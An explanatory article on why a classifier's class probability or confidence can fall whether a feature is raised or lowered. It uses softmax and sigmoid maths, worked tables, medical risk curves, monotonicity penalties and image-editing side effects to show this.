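# When raising and lowering a feature do not have opposite effects on a classifier's confidence

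## Classifiers, confidence and feature interventions

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a row of a table, a photograph or a stretch of text, to one of several classes. Some classifiers have only two classes, such as "male" and "female". A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tens of thousands of word pieces that could come next in a sentence. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and turn the scores into probabilities.

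A common way to learn what a classifier relies on is to change one feature of an input, run the model again and compare the outputs. If brightening a picture raises the probability of "daytime", darkening it often lowers that probability, but not always. A probability can rise and then fall as a feature increases, so changing the feature in either direction can lower the probability for an input near the peak.

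### From scores to probabilities

The raw score of a class is its logit. With two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of one of them, by convention the "positive" class:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.881 and a logit of −2 gives 0.119. Solving the formula for $z$ gives $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds, so each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The change in probability depends on the starting logit. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011.

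With more than two classes, each class $i$ has its own logit $z_i$, and the softmax function produces the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each class's softmax probability depends on every logit, because the denominator sums over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second logit rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the first class's probability drops to 0.259 although its own logit has not changed. Some reversals come from this dependence alone. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The sigmoid is the softmax for two classes with one of the two logits fixed at zero.

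### Class probability and confidence

Class probability and confidence both come from this calculation and are easy to confuse. The class probability is the probability the model gives to one named class, regardless of which class it predicts. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which is the largest softmax value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence this way for classifiers with several classes. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses the same method for language models, applying a softmax to the log-likelihoods of a list of possible answers and taking the maximum as the baseline measure of confidence.

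A classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, can rise when the probability of a particular class falls. Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and an edit lowers "cat" to 0.2. Confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because the model now predicts "dog". With two classes, confidence is the larger of two probabilities that sum to 1, so if it is plotted against either probability, the graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5.

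Papers use "confidence" inconsistently. Guo and colleagues switch to "confidence for the positive class" when they discuss two-class models, and note the change in a footnote. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) uses the word for both the probability of each class and the maximum of those probabilities. When someone reports that an edit "reduced confidence", it is worth checking which probability fell.

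Neither number has to match how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, about 80% are correct. Guo and colleagues measured an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in one 110-layer image network. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on methods for improving calibration, still describes modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 may therefore not be right 90% of the time, but researchers can still measure how that probability responds to a change in the input.

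### What counts as a feature

A feature is any property of an input that someone can raise or lower. The easiest kind to change is a column in a table, such as a penguin's bill depth in millimetres, because the experimenter only has to overwrite a number.

Visual attributes are harder to change, because an attribute such as the colour of a dog's fur is spread over many pixels. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler give an image-editing model a written instruction and gradually increase how strongly it follows the instruction. This produces a series of pictures of the same dog with an increasingly dark coat.

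A third option is a coordinate of an image generator, a model that builds a picture from a list of numbers called latent variables. Changing one number changes the picture, but raising it may not increase any recognisable attribute. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monotonicity Regularization* that even when one coordinate controls an object's size, nobody can tell which way to move it to make the object larger unless size and coordinate rise or fall together. "Raising the feature" then means raising the coordinate, and the effect on the visible attribute needs a separate check.

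A feature can also be a direction in a network's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Adding a multiple of this fixed direction to the activations while the model runs raises the feature, and subtracting it lowers the feature. For language models this is called steering, and it does not change the input text.

In all these cases, the step size is how far the feature moves from its original value. Step sizes are not comparable across kinds of feature. One unit along an activation direction usually lacks the obvious meaning of a one-millimetre change in bill size.

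### Changing a feature versus comparing inputs

An intervention sets a feature to a new value and runs the model again. Comparing outputs across inputs that already differ in the feature does not measure the same thing, because those inputs usually differ in other features as well.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example of a feature that correlates with a model's output without affecting it. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs always agree, so $x_2$ correlates perfectly with the output, yet overwriting $x_2$ does nothing. Treating this correlation as an effect can also distort a formal importance score. The paper computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over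 the orders in which the features could be added. When both inputs are 1, $x_2$ receives a credit of 1/4 if the calculation fills in missing features from cases that resemble the known ones, but zero if it fills them in without regard to the known ones, as an intervention would.

A feature can correlate with the class without affecting a trained network's predictions. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to separate pictures of horizontal bars from pictures of vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. When they flipped the colour of each test bar and kept everything else fixed, the predictions stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an established method that they class as correlation-based, gave colour a score of 1.0. On a balanced version of the data,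 both methods gave zero.

Interventions can also detect dependence on a feature when the predicted class never changes. Penzel and Denzler trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs and two more on sets in which fur colour correlated with species. As they darkened the coat of one light-furred dog, both biased networks switched their prediction. The ordinary network predicted "dog" throughout, but its score for "cat" still rose. Penzel and Denzler summarise each network's response as the average absolute change in output per step of the edit. For this image, the average was 0.0099 for the ordinary network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones, a small difference given that only the biased networks changed their prediction. Because the average ignores the direction of each change, a steady rise in output and a rise followed by a fall can also give the same value.

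An intervention of this kind is causal in a narrow sense. Janzing and colleagues stress that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Overwriting "bill depth" in a table shows how the model's output depends on that number, but reveals nothing about penguin biology. It can also produce a combination of measurements that no real penguin could have, because bill depth is correlated with body mass and flipper length.

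### Response curves and monotonicity

A single intervention gives one new output. Repeating it over a range of values gives a response curve, which plots the model's output for one input against the value of one feature, with everything else held fixed. The textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* ("ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things equal") describes the procedure for a table column, which is to choose evenly spaced values from the smallest to the largest in the data, put each into the row being studied, run the model each time, and join the outputs. A finer grid shows more detail but requires more runs.

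In the chapter's first example, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, estimates the probability that a penguin is female. For a male with a bill 20.6 millimetres deep, the curve of probability against bill depth reverses direction: lowering the depth at first raises that probability slightly, but lowering it further reduces the probability sharply. Very shallow bills may be unrealistic for this bird, so that end of the curve deserves less trust than the part near its actual bill depth.

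A curve without reversals is monotonic. Write $f(x)$ for the output when the feature has the value $x$ and all other features stay fixed. The curve is monotonically rising over a range if

$$f(a) \le f(b) \quad \text{for all } a < b \text{ in the range,}$$

and monotonically falling if $f(a) \ge f(b)$ for all such pairs. Flat stretches count as either. One pair out of order is enough to refute a claim that the curve rises monotonically. Confirming it takes every pair, which no finite set of tests covers when the feature is continuous. A feature that is only ever present or absent has a single pair of values and so cannot produce a reversal, which needs at least three.

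The definition also depends on which output $f$ is. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the predicted class, with the classes ordered from worst to best. In its example, a student's grade depends on a final score, which is either 0.3 times the quiz mark plus 0.6 times the exam mark plus 0.1 times the homework mark, or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in homework and no project scores 9.5, and an A requires 9. Changing the homework mark to anything from 0 to 10 moves the score between 9 and 10, but the grade stays an A. The score in this example is also monotonic, but in another model a probability could rise and fall without crossing the boundary between two classes, and the predicted class would still be monotonic.

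People also call a model "monotonic in" a feature when they mean claims of very different strength:

- Near one input: the curve keeps its direction in a small interval around the feature's actual value. For a smooth model a non-zero slope at that point settles it.
- Over a whole range, for one input: the curve never turns between the lowest and the highest value considered.
- For every input: the curves of all possible inputs rise, or all of them fall. Monteiro and colleagues state this with derivatives: the output's slope in each chosen feature must be at least zero at every point of the input space.
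- On average: the mean of many inputs' curves, known as the partial dependence curve, never turns. If three inputs gain 0.2 and a fourth loses 0.2, the average gains 0.1 and the fourth input disappears from view. The tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* warns that for complex models the behaviour at one observation can diverge from the overall pattern, especially where data are sparse.

It is hard to make a model monotonic for every input, even when training aims at it. Monteiro and colleagues compared networks trained with a penalty for decreasing in features that should raise the output. On a dataset of blog posts, where the output is a number rather than a class, networks penalized at random points from the whole input space broke the rule at only 0.05% of fresh random points. But they broke it at 79% of the real test cases, no better than networks trained without any penalty, which broke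 it at 76%. Random points in a space with many dimensions lie mostly near its edges, far from real data. (In a ball with ten dimensions, 99.9% of the volume is more than half a radius from the centre.) A model can therefore pass a monotonicity test at almost all random points and still fail it on most real inputs.

### A toy model with one reversal

An invented model with a single feature $x$ and two classes makes all this concrete. Its logit for the positive class is

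$$z(x) = 2 - (x - 3)^2$$

and the sigmoid turns the logit into a probability.

| Feature $x$ | Logit $z(x)$ | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.119 |

The response curve rises up to $x = 3$ and then falls, so it is monotonic on either side of 3 but not over the whole range. A two-sided query runs the model once with the feature raised and once with it lowered, and compares both outputs with the original. From $x = 2$ with a step size of 1, raising the feature increases the probability from 0.731 to 0.881 and lowering it reduces the probability to 0.119, as most people expect. From $x = 3$, a step of the same size in either direction reduces the probability from 0.881 to 0.731.

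Somebody who compared only $x = 2$ with $x = 4$ would see no difference and might conclude that the model ignores the feature. *Null importance* (2026) rules out this mistake by defining a feature as causally irrelevant only if the outcome has the same distribution at every value the feature could be set to, so a single matching pair does not prove that the feature is irrelevant. Testing every value is seldom practical, though, and many experiments test only one step up and one step down. What do we learn about a classifier by testing a feature in both directions?

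## Reversals that come from turning scores into probabilities

The toy model reverses because its logit rises and then falls. Outputs can also reverse when every logit is a straight line in the feature. Let $a$ be the distance the feature has moved from its original value, positive if somebody raised it and negative if somebody lowered it. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$z_k(a) = b_k + m_k a$$

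where $b_k$ is the logit at the original value and $m_k$ is its slope, which statisticians call the feature's coefficient for that class. Logistic regression has this form for two classes, and multinomial logistic regression has it for more. A smooth neural network comes close to it over a small enough step.

### Confidence with two classes

With two classes and a straight-line logit, the probability of the positive class is monotonic, because the sigmoid never changes direction. Confidence still follows a V, falling to 0.5 at the decision boundary and rising again on the other side. Suppose the logit is $0.5 + a$:

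| Change in feature $a$ | Logit | Probability of the positive class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.924 |

With a step size of 2, confidence rises in both directions, from 0.622 to 0.924 when the feature goes up and to 0.818 when it goes down. With a step size of 0.5, the two directions have opposite effects. A step towards the boundary increases confidence only if it is more than twice the distance to the boundary. That distance is 0.5 here, so the step must be larger than 1.

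In this model, raising and lowering the feature cannot both reduce confidence, because the confidence curve has a valley and no peak. If a two-class classifier does lose confidence both ways, its logit must be nonlinear in the feature somewhere between the tested values.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) avoids the V by considering only changes that keep the predicted class the same, so all the candidates lie on one arm of the V. Its method searches for small changes to an input that would push a logistic regression's confidence above or below a threshold. The confidence score is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which for two classes equals twice the usual confidence minus 1. In one example, the model predicts that a service worker earns less than 50,000 dollars, with a score of 57.8%. Changing the occupation to manager cuts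 the score to 30.1%, but the prediction stays the same because the model still gives the lower income a probability of about 0.65.

### Why a class probability can peak

With three or more classes, the probability of a single named class can reverse too. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

As $a$ grows, the first term changes at the rate $m_k$. The second changes at the rate $\sum_j m_j e^{z_j} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $\sum_j p_j m_j$. The derivative of $\ln p_k$ is the derivative of $p_k$ divided by $p_k$, so

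$$\frac{dp_k}{da} = p_k \left( m_k - \sum_j p_j m_j \right)$$

The sum is the average slope, with each class weighted by its current probability. A class gains probability when its slope is above this average and loses it when its slope is below, so even a class with a positive slope can lose probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same formula for neural networks and point out that if a feature raises every logit at the same rate, no probability changes, however large that rate is.

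The average itself changes as the feature moves. Call it $\bar m$ and differentiate again:

$$\frac{d\bar m}{da} = \sum_j m_j \frac{dp_j}{da} = \sum_j p_j m_j^2 - \bar m^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the slopes under the current probabilities. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the slopes are equal. Otherwise, the average slope keeps growing as the feature rises. It approaches the lowest slope of any class when the feature is very low and the highest when the feature is very high.

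The class with the highest slope is therefore always above the average, so its probability rises throughout, and the class with the lowest slope is always below the average, so its probability falls throughout. A class in between starts above the average, and the average overtakes it once, so its probability has exactly one peak and no valleys. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this argument to prove a theorem about steering in a simplified language model. With only two classes there is no class in between, which is why $p$ was monotonic above.

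Confidence may peak far from the feature's original value, even outside any realistic range. Tests near the original value would then find that confidence only rises or only falls as the feature increases.

### A three-class example

Take three classes with slopes 0, 1 and 3 and equal starting logits.

| Change in feature $a$ | Class 1 (slope 0) | Class 2 (slope 1) | Class 3 (slope 3) | Average slope |
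|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.365 |
| −0.23 | 0.436 | 0.346 | 0.218 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 2.646 |

Class 2 has a positive slope, but raising the feature by 1 cuts its probability from 0.333 to 0.114, and lowering it by 1 cuts the probability to 0.260. When the feature rises, class 3's logit increases three times as fast as class 2's, so probability shifts from class 2 to class 3. Lowering the feature reduces class 2's logit but leaves class 1's unchanged, so probability shifts to class 1.

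The probability of class 2 peaks at $a = -0.23$, slightly below the original value, where the average slope is exactly 1. The result of a two-sided query therefore depends on the step size. Lowering the feature by 0.1 raises the probability to 0.342, so the two directions have opposite effects. Lowering it by more than about 0.48 takes the probability below its starting value, so both directions reduce it.

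In this model, raising the feature increases confidence from 0.333 to 0.844, and lowering it increases confidence to 0.705. Confidence rises in both cases because the model predicts class 3 after the feature is raised and class 1 after it is lowered. Both changes also reduce the probability of class 2, so an experimenter could correctly report either that both made the model more confident or that both made class 2 less likely.

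Confidence can also fall whether the feature is raised or lowered. If class 2 starts with a logit of 3 and the other two classes start at 0, the model predicts class 2 with a probability of 0.909. Raising the feature by 1 reduces this to 0.721 and lowering it by 1 reduces it to 0.876, with class 2 still predicted in both cases. Over a wider range, the confidence curve is shaped like a W with a rounded middle, so it reverses three times even though every logit is a straight line. Confidence falls to about 0.5 at $a = -3$, where classes 1 and 2 tie, rises to 0.914 at $a = -0.23$, falls to about 0.5 again at $a = 1.5$, where classes 2 and 3 tie, and then rises towards 1.

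### Fitted models with a class in between

Ordinary regressions on real data also have classes whose slope lies between those of other classes. In the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Multinomial Logit Models* (2020), Clay Ford uses the lengths of 59 alligators from a lake in Florida to predict whether an alligator mainly eats fish, invertebrates or something else. With the slope for "other" set to 0, the slope is −0.11 per metre for fish and −2.47 for invertebrates. Although the slope for fish is negative, the probability of fish rises from 0.15 for a one-metre alligator to 0.76 for a four-metre one, because the logit for invertebrates falls much faster.

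The fitted slope for fish lies between those of the other two classes, so its fitted probability must peak somewhere. The coefficients put the peak at about 3.55 metres, where the probability is 0.765, hardly more than at four metres. The data are too limited to establish that the peak exists. The 95% confidence interval for the fish slope runs from −1.12 to 0.90, and if the true slope were positive, fish would have the highest slope of the three and no peak.

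In a larger regression, the sign of an effect changes from person to person. *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, by Rodríguez, models whether 1,717 young men in 1987 were in school, at home or working. The coefficient on an indicator for being Black is 0 for school (the baseline), 0.311 for work and 0.813 for home, so work's coefficient is in between. The derivative of the probability of working ranges from −0.125 to +0.059 depending on a man's other characteristics, and averages −0.041. Every man in the data has a negative derivative for school and a positive one for home, as the formula requires for the lowest and highest slopes. An indicator with two values cannot produce a reversal in one man's curve, but the sign of each derivative still depends on whether that outcome's slope is above or below the average slope. Rodríguez calls it a common mistake to read the positive coefficient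 for work as a higher probability of working. It means only that the odds of working rather than being in school are 37% higher.

### Choosing what to measure

Whether an experimenter finds a reversal in such a model depends on which output they record.

| Output | Reversals when logits are straight lines | What it hides | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a named class | One peak for each class with an in-between slope | Changes in the logits when the probability is near 0 or 1 | Will this probability cross a threshold? |
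| Logit of one class | None | What happens to the other logits | With several classes, few questions on its own |
| Difference of two logits | None | Every class outside the pair | Does the feature favour one class over the other? |
| Confidence | Valleys where the prediction changes, and sometimes peaks | Which class the model predicts | How sure is the model of whatever it predicts? |

With several classes, a single logit is the hardest choice to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, even if that amount depends on the input. Subtracting $a^2$ from all three logits in the example above makes each of them rise and then fall, but every probability stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this that individual logits and their gradients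 are "meaningless on their own". The same problem arises in regression, where Paolino (2020), in *Predicted Probabilities and Inference with Multinomial Logit*, warns that coefficients vary with the choice of baseline class. In the example, class 2 has slope 1 when class 1 is the baseline and slope −2 when class 3 is the baseline, but the model's predictions are identical.

Someone can deliberately cause this in a real network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier, that alters its logits but not its probabilities. The change did not affect heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a class, when they were calculated from probabilities. But heatmaps calculated from logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, almost regardless of the class.

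Logits do seem to carry information in ordinary networks that no one has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a class's logit partly reflects how typical the input is of that class, which is different from how the model tells the classes apart. They therefore recommend that people who test a model by deleting pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than rely on logits alone.

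Changing a feature has little effect on a class's probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The factor $p_k$ makes the derivative small near 0, and near 1 the average slope is close to $m_k$, so the bracket nearly vanishes. This is a reason to use logits instead, as in StylEx, a method for testing image attributes in both directions. Taking the logarithm of the probability makes effects on unlikely classes easier to see, but it doesn't remove or move any peaks, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does.

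Research on attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to an output, has not settled whether to use probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. They prefer logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique that uses the gradient at a single input and so works poorly when gradients vanish. They argue that methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline input should be more robust with probabilities. The experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, with methods in the Grad-CAM family doing better with probabilities and path methods doing better with logits. Lerma and Lucas's case is mostly theoretical, so the disagreement gives little reason to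 treat either output as the default, but it is a good reason to state which one an experiment used.

To interpret a reversal, one can use the difference between two logits, which does not depend on the arbitrary shift. In a two-class model with a single logit, that logit is already such a difference.

### Are these reversals artefacts?

The feature changes every logit at a constant rate, and the reversal appears only when the logits are converted to probabilities. If the question is what evidence the feature adds, the reversal is therefore an artefact of the measure. In the three-class example, each extra unit of the feature multiplies the odds of class 2 against class 1 by 2.72 and divides the odds of class 2 against class 3 by 7.39, whatever the feature's starting value.

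But people often act on probabilities. Suppose a system sends a case to a human reviewer whenever the probability of class 2 is at least 0.3. At the feature's original value, the probability is 0.333, so the reviewer sees the case. Raising or lowering the feature by 1 brings the probability below 0.3, so the reviewer no longer sees it. The reversal therefore affects which cases get reviewed, and someone who looked only at the constant slope for class 2 would be misled about this.

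Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, makes much the same distinction for two-class models in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. He calls the dependence "mechanical" when it comes only from the curve that turns scores into probabilities, and "conceptual" when the variables really influence each other's effects. In his example, researchers text the parents of students who miss homework. If they want to know how likely a student is to get an A, the ceiling on strong students' grades is real and they should use probabilities. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are, the ceiling interferes with measuring involvement and the coefficient is more informative. With more than two classes, the researcher also has to name the pair of classes being compared, because a coefficient is meaningful only relative to a baseline class.

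An experimenter who sees only probabilities can still recover these comparisons, because $\ln(p_i/p_j)$ equals $z_i - z_j$. In the example, raising the feature by 1 changes $\ln(p_2/p_1)$ by +1 and $\ln(p_2/p_3)$ by −2, and lowering it by 1 changes them by −1 and +2. Logits that change linearly with the feature produce equal and opposite changes like these, so the softmax alone can account for the drop in class 2's probability in both directions. If one of these log-ratios falls both when the feature is raised and when it is lowered, the softmax cannot be the whole explanation, and at least one logit must change nonlinearly.

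## Reversals learned from data and reversals caused by the edit

A logit can change direction for two unrelated reasons. The classifier may have learned from its training data that the middle values of a feature mean something different from the extremes. Or the edit may have changed something besides the feature, reversing the output even though the classifier responds steadily to the feature itself. Both can produce the same response curve, so an experimenter can't use the outputs alone to determine which one happened.

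### Features with a best middle value

Many bodily measurements have a healthy middle range, so models of medical risk often learn reversals. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimated patients' risk of death with generalized additive models. A model of this kind gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves to get the logit:

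$$z = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Changing a patient's sodium level affects only the sodium term, so on the logit scale the response curve has the same shape for every patient. There are only two outcomes, death and survival, so the softmax effects described above do not occur, and the probability reverses exactly where the logit does.

The sodium curves come from three releases of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one hospital, with 24,509 hospitalizations in the oldest release and 76,540 in the newest. In all three releases, risk is low between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L) and rises on both sides. Changing a patient's recorded sodium from 140 to either 130 or 150 increases the predicted risk of death. If the model still predicts survival, its confidence falls in both directions. This reversal matches the medical knowledge that too little and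 too much sodium are both dangerous.

At 150 mEq/L the curve reverses again. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than those at 145, although nobody thinks extreme sodium levels protect people. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the drop to treatment. In the newest records, patients received more water and electrolyte replacement once their sodium passed this threshold, while milder cases often went undertreated.

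Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has a similar curve. In records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, the risk of death dips at about 1 mg/dL, a healthy level, and peaks at about 3.5. In the newest MIMIC release, the risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. Simulations show how treatment could produce such a peak. If doctors treat every patient above a threshold and nobody below it, the risk drops abruptly at the threshold. If they follow the threshold only loosely, the risk falls more gradually and the curve has a hump.

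Lengerich and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that a dip in risk usually marks a healthy range and a peak often marks a hidden influence such as treatment. Their automatic search for reversals relies on this rule by looking only for peaks, so its results can't confirm it. The treatment records are better evidence, but they are still observational, and the paper says prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause.

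Whether the second reversal in the sodium curve is a fault depends on what the model is for. The lower risk above 155 is accurate if a hospital wants to predict who will die under its current care. But a hospital that used the same curve to decide who needs care could withhold treatment from the patients who benefit most. The curve is not evidence that raising a patient's sodium makes the patient safer.

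### An attribute whose meaning changes along the way

A visual attribute can also mean different things at different points on its scale. Penzel and Denzler imagine editing a photograph of a young person with brown hair so that the hair gradually turns grey and then white. As the hair turns grey, an age classifier might become less certain and then predict an older age. Once the hair is completely white, it might predict a young age again, because some young people bleach their hair platinum blonde.

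This is a plausible thought experiment, not a result. The edit changes hair colour along a single scale, but the classifier may be using two cues, greying and bleaching, at different parts of that scale. Comparing brown with white would show almost no effect, while a step from grey towards either brown or white would reduce the probability of "old". If young people with white hair really do bleach it, the classifier is right to respond this way, and a developer who forced its output to rise steadily with hair lightness would make the classifier worse.

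### Jagged curves

Some reversals come from chance variation in the training data and don't reflect a real pattern. A decision tree compares a feature with fixed thresholds, so its response curve moves in steps, and a model that adds up many trees has more of them. The height of each step depends on the training cases that fall there. Suppose the true risk of death is close to 10% and rises slowly. In a group of 20 patients, the observed death rate has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, which can easily put neighbouring steps in the wrong order. In a group of 2,000, the standard error is about 0.67 points.

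*A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) shows this noise in hospital data. It sorts patients into bins by a learned severity score and plots how often each outcome occurred in each bin. The curves have small local reversals, which the paper attributes to limited samples and sparse labels. It also plots isotonic fits, the best-fitting curves that never fall. An isotonic fit shows the overall trend, but it would also smooth away a real reversal, so it can't show which reversals are noise.

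Refitting the model on resampled data is a better check. If a reversal appears in only some of the refitted models, it is probably noise. Lengerich and colleagues use 100 rounds of resampling to put confidence intervals around each curve. They use trees because smoother models miss real jumps at treatment thresholds.

Resampling can't detect an error that affects all the data. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which fits additive models whose curves are small neural networks, describes one such error in intensive-care records. Data preparation often replaces a missing measurement with the average value. But doctors often skip a test because the patient seems healthy, so the patients with filled-in values really are healthier than others with average readings. The risk curve then drops suddenly at the average, to about the level of healthy patients. A drop exactly at the average suggests that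 missing values caused it. The paper leaves some other parts of its curves unexplained, including a drop in risk near a bilirubin level of 35, which it describes as needing further investigation.

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* uses an additive model partly because people can inspect each learned risk function and delete inappropriate ones. An ordinary image network has no separate function for hair colour to delete.

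### Forcing a curve to be monotonic

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which way an output should move. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants, where more years of experience should never reduce an applicant's score. One option is to choose a model that cannot break this rule. A network with no negative weights, for example, can only rise with its inputs if its activation functions also only rise, but this restriction costs accuracy. Another design computes its output as

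$$H(x) = H(0) + \int_0^x h(t)\,dt$$

where a neural network produces $h$ and its values are always positive. The integral can only grow as $x$ rises. Training becomes more complicated, because the learning algorithm has to work through the integral.

The more flexible option is to use an ordinary network and add a penalty to its training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{i \in M} \max\left(0, -\frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

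Here $h$ is the network's output and $M$ is the set of features that should never lower $h$ when they increase. A positive slope incurs no penalty, and a slope of −0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25. $D$ determines the inputs at which training checks the slopes, and Monteiro and colleagues found that this choice matters a great deal. The table gives the percentage of points at which their networks had a slope in the wrong direction, both for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and for a dataset of loans.

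| Where training applied the penalty | COMPAS, random points | COMPAS, test cases | Loans, random points | Loans, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.45 | 92.84 | 99.11 | 100.00 |
| Random points | 0.01 | 2.16 | 0.00 | 6.94 |
| Training cases | 6.41 | 0.00 | 14.47 | 0.04 |
| Mixtures of training cases and random points | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The networks were monotonic mainly where training had enforced it. A monotonicity penalty applied at random points fails on some real cases, and it failed much more severely on the blog data described earlier. If the penalty is applied at training cases instead, it fails in the rest of the input space. An edited row may be unlike any training case, so a loan model that looks monotonic on its test set could still respond in the wrong direction when someone edits an input.

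Monteiro and colleagues fix most of this by applying the penalty at points between pairs of training cases and random points, which fills in the space between the data and the edges. On COMPAS, test accuracy was slightly lower, at 68.3% against 68.5% without a penalty. The zeros in the table still come from finite samples. A penalty of this kind can't guarantee monotonicity unless someone also verifies the trained network, which can take a lot of computation.

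A constraint also has to suit the feature and the output. If the model's predicted risk were forced to rise with sodium, the model would miss the real danger of low levels. Forcing risk to rise with creatinine above the healthy range would remove the peak that treatment seems to cause. That might be sensible for deciding who needs care, although the model would fit the recorded deaths less well. With three or more classes, a class's probability can still peak even if training forces its logit to rise throughout.

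### Edits that change other attributes

When an experimenter overwrites a number in a table, the other columns stay as they were. An edit to a picture often changes other attributes too. Suppose an edit of strength $a$ changes the intended attribute $u$ and a side attribute $v$. The logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{da} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}\,\frac{du}{da} + \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}\,\frac{dv}{da}$$

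If all four of these rates are constant, the logit is still a straight line. Its slope is a wrong measure of the effect of $u$, but it doesn't change sign. A reversal can occur if the side attribute changes unevenly. For example, suppose a gender classifier's logit for "female" rises by 1 for each unit of hair length and falls by 3 for each unit of beard. An edit that lengthens the hair adds no beard over the first unit, then adds one unit of beard for each further unit of hair. The logit rises by 1 over the first unit and falls by 2 over the next, so lengthening the hair by two units lowers the logit by 1. If shortening the hair doesn't affect the beard, shortening it by two units lowers the logit by 2. Both edits reduce the probability of "female", even though the classifier is monotonic in hair length.

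Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found this kind of side effect with a real image generator, StyleGAN2. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, they tested gender classifiers on faces it generated. When their method lengthened men's hair, it often added facial hair too. They think this is probably why longer hair did not increase the classifiers' errors on men, which suggests the two changes roughly cancelled out.

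To find their edits, the researchers asked people to rate 5,000 generated faces, then fitted a linear model for each attribute to predict the ratings from the generator's latent variables. Each model gives a direction in which its attribute increases, but these directions overlap. For example, moving along the uncorrected direction for shorter hair also made the faces more masculine. The researchers therefore made each direction perpendicular to those of all the other attributes.

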